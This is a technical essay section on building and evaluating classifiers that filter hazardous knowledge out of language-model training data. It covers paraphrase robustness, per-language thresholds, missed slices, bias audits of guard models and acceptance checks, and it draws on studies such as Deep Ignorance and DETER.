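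A guard might give five versions of a text safety scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.98. The mean is 0.51, so training towards it would lead the guard to rate all five as just about safe. The quartiles in log-odds are −1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, which give a skewness of 0.70 and a target of 0.20. Training towards this target instead lowers the two high scores and keeps the verdict unsafe.

The rule still relies on the guard being right about most versions. For example, scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 lead to a target of 0.80. If the text is unsafe, training on that target pushes the guard to miss all five versions. A hazard classifier's scores run in the opposite direction, so its developer has to subtract them from 1 before applying the rule, which would otherwise favour leniency.

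### How much the training helped

Pinneri and Louizos report that the skew-aware method cut variability across paraphrases by about 58%, which matches a fall in the average flip rate from 36.1% to 14.9%. They also report that it improved accuracy by about 2.5%, which is a relative gain on BeaverTails equal to about 1.6 percentage points.

The 58% is hard to interpret because the average gives all three bands equal weight and training moves responses from one band to another. For example, temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same number, so it cannot change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Used alone, it still lowered the average flip rate to 21.1% by changing which responses were in which band.

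Pinneri and Louizos also give results with scores split only at 0.5, which avoids this problem with temperature scaling. The average flip rate across the six guards fell from 68% to 45% for responses originally scored as unsafe. For responses originally scored as safe, it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, with increases in five of the six guards.

Even the fall on the unsafe side may be partly due to a change in which responses are counted. The table shows the smallest whole numbers that fit the published rates for three guards.

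| Guard model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.49%, or 31 of 39 | 36.78%, or 32 of 87 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.44%, or 29 of 43 | 46.84%, or 37 of 79 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.66%, or 47 of 59 | 65.35%, or 66 of 101 |

If these are the true counts, the number of flipped responses didn't fall, and the rates fell because the trained guards scored many more responses as unsafe. This is only a suspicion, because the true counts could be multiples of these. A developer can check this by counting flips on one fixed set of documents before and after training.

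The evidence that the training generalises to unseen styles is mixed. Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on responses rewritten in Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate styles. Flip rates in the unsafe band fell for all six guards, though the samples were again probably small. But flip rates rose in 4 of the 18 combinations of guard and band, three of them in the safe band. For the larger Granite model, the flip rate for confidently safe responses rose from 19% to 27%. In a hazard filter, flips like these would remove harmless documents because of their style.

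All of these texts are short chatbot answers, some only a sentence long. Changing a few words in a 2,000-word document may affect a filter's score less, because the rest of the text still supports the same classification, while rewriting the whole document as a tutorial may affect it more. No one has measured either effect for a hazard filter.

### Labelled rewrites and near misses

A developer can use a document's existing label as the target for every rewrite that keeps the hazard. Unlike the consistency loss, training on these targets can correct a student that misses most of the versions. Hazard filters already have a teacher to supply the labels.

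Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this on a guard that screens chatbot requests. Each harmful training request had three wordings that differed in how directly they stated its aim. Some versions of the guard also trained on harmless requests rewritten in the same way. Others trained on near misses, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Karne set every threshold to flag 1% of ordinary requests.

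| Training examples | Recall on indirect harmful requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful rewrites | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
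| The same, plus ready-made near misses | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| The same, plus near misses in all three wordings instead | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When the only rewrites in its training data were of harmful requests, the guard classifier learned to use indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding rewrites of harmless requests mostly fixed this but reduced recall somewhat.

The ready-made near misses hardly reduced false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words, and they eliminated the gain on other benchmarks. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on indirect harmful requests fell from 42% to under 4%. Most of these near misses were indirect, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect requests as harmless.

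Near misses worked better when Karne rewrote them in all three wordings. That version also penalized changes to the original guard's scores on harmless text, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

For a hazard filter, good near misses share the technical vocabulary but don't teach the hazardous technique. For the bread-baking student, they might include a history of sourdough or a study of yeast genetics. Near misses should appear in every form that the hazardous examples do. O'Brien and colleagues' rewrites lacked this balance because most were hazardous.

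Karne didn't test consistency training, and Pinneri and Louizos didn't test labelled paraphrases, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods. Both methods adjusted weights throughout the guard model. A student model may gain less if only its head is trained and its encoder is frozen, because the head can't change how the encoder represents unfamiliar wording.

It makes sense to train first on labelled rewrites with matching near misses, then try consistency training on slices of the data with few labels. The developer should keep at least one form of text, such as forum posts, out of training and compare the results on it. Consistency training is worth keeping only if it reduces flips on that held-out text without lowering recall or removing more harmless text.

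Rewrites can also help without retraining. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, have a language model write several versions of a text and average the detector's scores. This assumes that the detector is right about most wordings, so it won't help on a slice where the student misses nearly every hazard. Rewriting a whole corpus would also take too much computation, but a developer could rewrite only the documents that score near the threshold. If the corpus already contains rephrasings, they only need scoring.

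## Setting thresholds when some gaps remain

Even after new labels and retraining, a student classifier will do poorly on some slices, and others will have too few known hazardous documents to measure its recall. The developer still has to decide how to handle the documents in those slices.

### Four choices for one slice

Suppose a slice has a million Polish web pages, 500 of them hazardous. At the English threshold, the student removes 200 of the hazardous pages and 2,000 harmless ones. The developer can accept this result, lower the threshold for Polish, have the teacher judge the pages, or remove the whole slice. The table also includes combining a lower threshold with the teacher's judgments.

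| Choice | Hazards missed | Harmless pages lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the misses | 300 | 2,000 | 1 GPU-hour |
| Lower the threshold | 100 | 50,000 | 1 GPU-hour |
| Have the teacher judge every page | 50 | 5,000 | 110 GPU-hours |
| Lower the threshold, then have the teacher judge the flagged pages | 140 | up to 5,000 | 6 GPU-hours |
| Remove the slice | 0 | 999,500 | none |

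The teacher here recognises 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pages. Its computing time is based on judging each page once, at the speed of the Mistral model in JQL. The student's time is based on about 2 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per document, derived from O'Brien and colleagues' figures. The combined row has 140 misses if the student and the teacher make independent mistakes.

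Lowering the threshold loses 240 more harmless pages for each extra hazardous page it catches. Using the teacher on every page loses only 12, so it is clearly better for a slice of this size, provided experts have confirmed that the teacher can classify Polish documents. Using the teacher doesn't scale to the whole web, because a billion pages would take about 110,000 GPU-hours, seven times what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their language models.

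Removing the slice would lose almost 20,000 harmless pages for each of the 50 hazards that the teacher misses. That could be reasonable for a small archive full of hazardous papers, but hardly for a whole language. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested something similar on English Wikipedia. They trained small language models without the biology articles, then also without those on medicine, chemistry or the environment. The stricter filter lowered the model's biology knowledge further, but it damaged the neighbouring subjects so much that the narrow filter offered a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping those subjects. The stricter filter also added little protection against fine-tuning. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million under the narrow filter.

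Accepting the misses makes most sense when a slice has very few hazards. If recall is uncertain, the developer should enter the lower end of its confidence interval in the table, or zero if nobody has measured it.

### One threshold, separate thresholds or a fixed share

In principle, a single threshold can work for the whole corpus. Suppose the developer would give up R harmless documents to remove one more hazardous document, and a document has probability p of being hazardous. Removing it is worthwhile if pR > 1 − p, or equivalently if p > 1 / (R + 1). For R = 99, the threshold is 1%.

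This works only if a score corresponds to the same probability in every slice. A student trained on English may give hazardous Polish text low scores. Even in a slice the student handles well, the probability that corresponds to a given score depends on how common hazardous documents are. About 34% of the training labels in *Deep Ignorance* were hazardous. If a student's scores were accurate probabilities on that mix, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of about 0.1% in a slice where 0.05% of documents are hazardous, and about 7.5% in a slice where 4% are.

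Besides the Polish slice, the next table includes 100,000 virology papers, of which 4,000 are hazardous, and 10 million English web pages, of which 2,000 are hazardous. The separate thresholds differ from the shared one only for Polish.

| Policy | Virology hazards missed | English web hazards missed | Polish hazards missed | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 200 | 200 | 300 | 71,000 |
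| Separate thresholds | 200 | 200 | 100 | 119,000 |
| Remove the top 1% of each slice | at least 3,000 | 120 | 210 | 108,000 |

Removing the same share of every collection ignores differences in how common hazards are. Removing 1% of the virology papers takes out 1,000 documents, so it misses at least three quarters of the 4,000 hazards even if the classifier ranks the papers perfectly. Removing 1% of the English web pages takes out about 98,000 harmless documents. The Apertus toxicity filter used a fixed share of 5% for each language. Because a fixed share needs no labels, it is a sensible way to choose documents for the teacher to read, but not to choose which ones to delete.

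Setting a separate threshold for each slice requires labelled hazardous texts from that slice. The developer should use some of them to choose the threshold and the rest to measure recall, because a threshold tuned to catch 18 of 20 known hazardous texts may catch a smaller share of new ones.

### The thresholds in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final training stage, called annealing. They also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of those in the main training stage. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of the annealing documents and 8.42% of the main-stage ones.

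The 0.94% removed at a threshold of 0.5 comes to about 3.9 million documents. If the sample that Llama labelled is representative of all the pages the blocklist flagged, Llama, the teacher, would remove roughly the same number, though not necessarily the same documents. Llama would probably call most of the extra documents removed at 0.0105 harmless.

The paper gives no benchmark scores for the model with the 0.5 threshold, so it doesn't show how much the lower threshold helped. But O'Brien and colleagues released that model, so anyone can test it.

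They do compare the blocklist alone with the two-stage filter, in which the student, with a threshold of 0.0105, selects which flagged documents to remove. The first WMDP column covers the 868 biology questions that are hard to guess. For the second column, the model rated each answer without seeing the other options. Random guessing would score about 25% on both.

| Main stage | Annealing stage | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
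|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter clearly reduced WMDP knowledge, but the results don't show which reduced it most. With 868 questions, chance alone can move a score by about 3 points either way. In the annealing stage, the student put back about 3.9 million documents that the blocklist had flagged, with no clear effect on WMDP scores.

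Most of the two-stage filter's apparent lead in the general scores comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The model trained with the two-stage filter throughout scored 51.8%, compared with 47.3% for the blocklist and 47.1% for no filter. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team briefly trained two of the models on multiple-choice questions, so these scores depend on much more than the filter. On MMLU, the two-stage model was only 0.7 points ahead of the blocklist model. Broad tests like these are also a weak check of a model's knowledge of the infectious-disease research that the filters removed.

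### Random errors and missed slices

Rathi and Radford tested how classification errors affect a trained model. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate to about 15%. Small increases like this sharply weakened the filter, but further errors mattered less once the error rate was high.

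Shilov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. Even a small share of missed Spanish text noticeably improved the model's Spanish. This was a severe test, since 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens, far more than 1% of the text on a rare hazard would be.

A low threshold, which removes more text, can make up for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford found that, given enough scale, removing more text brought models closer to the goal of weak medical knowledge and strong general knowledge. A low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, but a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. The models still did somewhat worse on non-medical text. This approach should work better for English than for Javanese, where a low threshold might leave too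 little text to learn from.

Random errors are a poor model of a missed language or source, because missing a whole language or source can leave every document about a technique in the training data. Suppose a corpus describes 1,000 hazardous techniques in ten documents each, and the filter misses 10% of these documents. If the misses are random, about 650 techniques still have at least one document after filtering, but only about two have five or more. Now suppose the missed documents are all those in one language, and 100 of the techniques are described only in that language. Those 100 techniques still have all ten of their documents.

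Whether the missed language or the random misses are worse depends on how many documents a model needs to learn a technique. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately 38 models recalled scholarly references, and found that recall rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how common the topic was in training data. On such a curve, a model may learn almost nothing from one document but a lot from ten, which would make the missed language worse. The random misses would be worse for a model large enough to learn a technique from a single document.

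If a filter misses a language, the gap is also harder to notice, because an English test may not reveal what the model learned from that language. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports how much a document in one language helps a model answer questions in another, compared with a document in the language of the question. It helped 0.9% as much for English and Arabic and 1.9% as much for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% as much in a model with 7 billion. At 5.9%, a hundred documents in another language help about as much as six in the language of the question. A model could therefore use what it learned from missed Arabic documents to answer questions in Arabic, even if its English score looks fine.

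Shilov and colleagues also propose a training method that tolerates some misses. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets labelled documents on that subject change only this part, and deletes it after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject tend to change the same part. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. On Wikipedia, the method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

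The models were very small, and the unlabelled Spanish stories were just like the labelled ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would absorb Polish hazards if all the labelled hazards were English.

### Tests that share the filter's blind spots

A test can miss the same documents as the filter if both rely on the same classifier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi removed the 20% of a web corpus that a classifier scored as most medical. They then used the same classifier to build part of their test, with high-scoring documents as the medical set and documents that passed the filter as the general set.

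If the classifier misses a kind of medical page, those pages stay in the training data and also end up in the general test set. The model learns medicine from them, and the test measures this as general knowledge that the filter preserved. Glarou and Jaggi warn that their test sets "may share blind spots" with the selection of training data. They also tested on PubMed papers and medical exam questions, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They didn't test what happens when the classifier misses a whole branch of medicine.

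*Deep Ignorance* has a milder version of this problem. The papers it uses as hazardous training examples include those behind the WMDP questions, so the student classifier may miss a technique that none of its training papers cover, and the questions won't cover it either.

*DETER* also shows why one classifier may need two thresholds. Besides removing text, Glarou and Jaggi used the 5% with the highest scores to train the model to predict medical text badly. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of PubMed text needed to undo the protection from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little. A harmless document that the filter removes by mistake is only missing from training, but one in the top 5% makes the model worse at its subject, so a stricter threshold is sensible for the second use.

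### Whose harmless text gets lost

Lower thresholds remove more harmless text, and the losses may fall mainly on text about certain groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training data and three guard models. The filters detect hateful, toxic or sexual text, not hazardous knowledge. The guard models cover more kinds of harm, and Llama Guard's categories include weapons, but these models are designed to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The study compared how often each filter or guard model flagged sentences that mention different groups of people, using English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table omits the fourth filter, HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

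| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The list of sexual words and all three guard models flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often, but the list of slurs and the Dolma classifier did not. Some differences between regions were even larger. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

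These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They don't measure how often the filters flag text about each group, and some of the differences may come from the kinds of sentences the filters picked out.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures probably overstate the error rate across the web. The sentences the students wanted to keep included 76 with practical information, such as one on how doctors examine warts.

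Nobody seems to have audited a hazard filter in this way. Its false alarms would probably affect different text, such as health advice about infectious diseases, and might do the most harm to people in countries where those diseases are common. Separate thresholds can also cause a filter to remove more harmless text in one language than in another. In the invented example, the lower Polish threshold removes 5% of harmless Polish pages, while the filter removes 0.5% of harmless English ones. A developer should report the share of harmless text removed from each slice alongside the filter's recall on that slice.

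### Acceptance checks

The developer should set both the slices and the limits that the filter has to meet before seeing the results. The limits below are only examples.

| Check | Example of a limit | What to do if the filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in each slice | The interval's lower end is at least 80% wherever there are more than 100 expected hazards | Lower the threshold or use the teacher |
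| Removed text, 200 documents per slice | The filter removes under 2% of harmless text, and no harmless subject loses most of its documents | Have the teacher recheck flagged documents |
| Kept text, a random sample per slice | Experts find no type of hazard that the labels lack | Label more of that type and retrain |
| Trained model, in each main language | It scores close to guessing on hazard questions where an unfiltered model scores well above it | Search the kept text for the source of the knowledge |

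Experts should read the removed and kept samples without seeing the scores. The kept sample matters most for finding blind spots, and it has to include documents that the blocklist never passed to the student.

The trained model should be tested against an unfiltered model of the same size. If both score 25% on Polish questions with four options, which is the score expected from guessing, the filter may have worked, or the models may be bad at Polish. Harmless science questions in Polish can help show which explanation is right. Some of the hazard questions should come from documents in the weak slices, since translated WMDP questions cover only what is in WMDP. Research on unlearning also supports testing in several languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that methods that erase knowledge in English often have inconsistent effects in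 other languages.

The format of the questions can change the result too. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On health questions that required written answers, the document-filtered model did clearly better than the token-filtered one. A test should therefore include written answers as well as multiple choice.

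A low score can also mean that the model is unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so the filtered model did know less.

It is better to find a gap before the expensive training run. Small models answer WMDP questions too poorly for their scores to be very informative, but the developer can train two of them, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and measure how well each predicts held-out hazardous documents from every slice. If the filtered model predicts hazardous English papers much worse than the unfiltered one but hazardous Polish forum threads just as well, the filter is probably missing the Polish threads.
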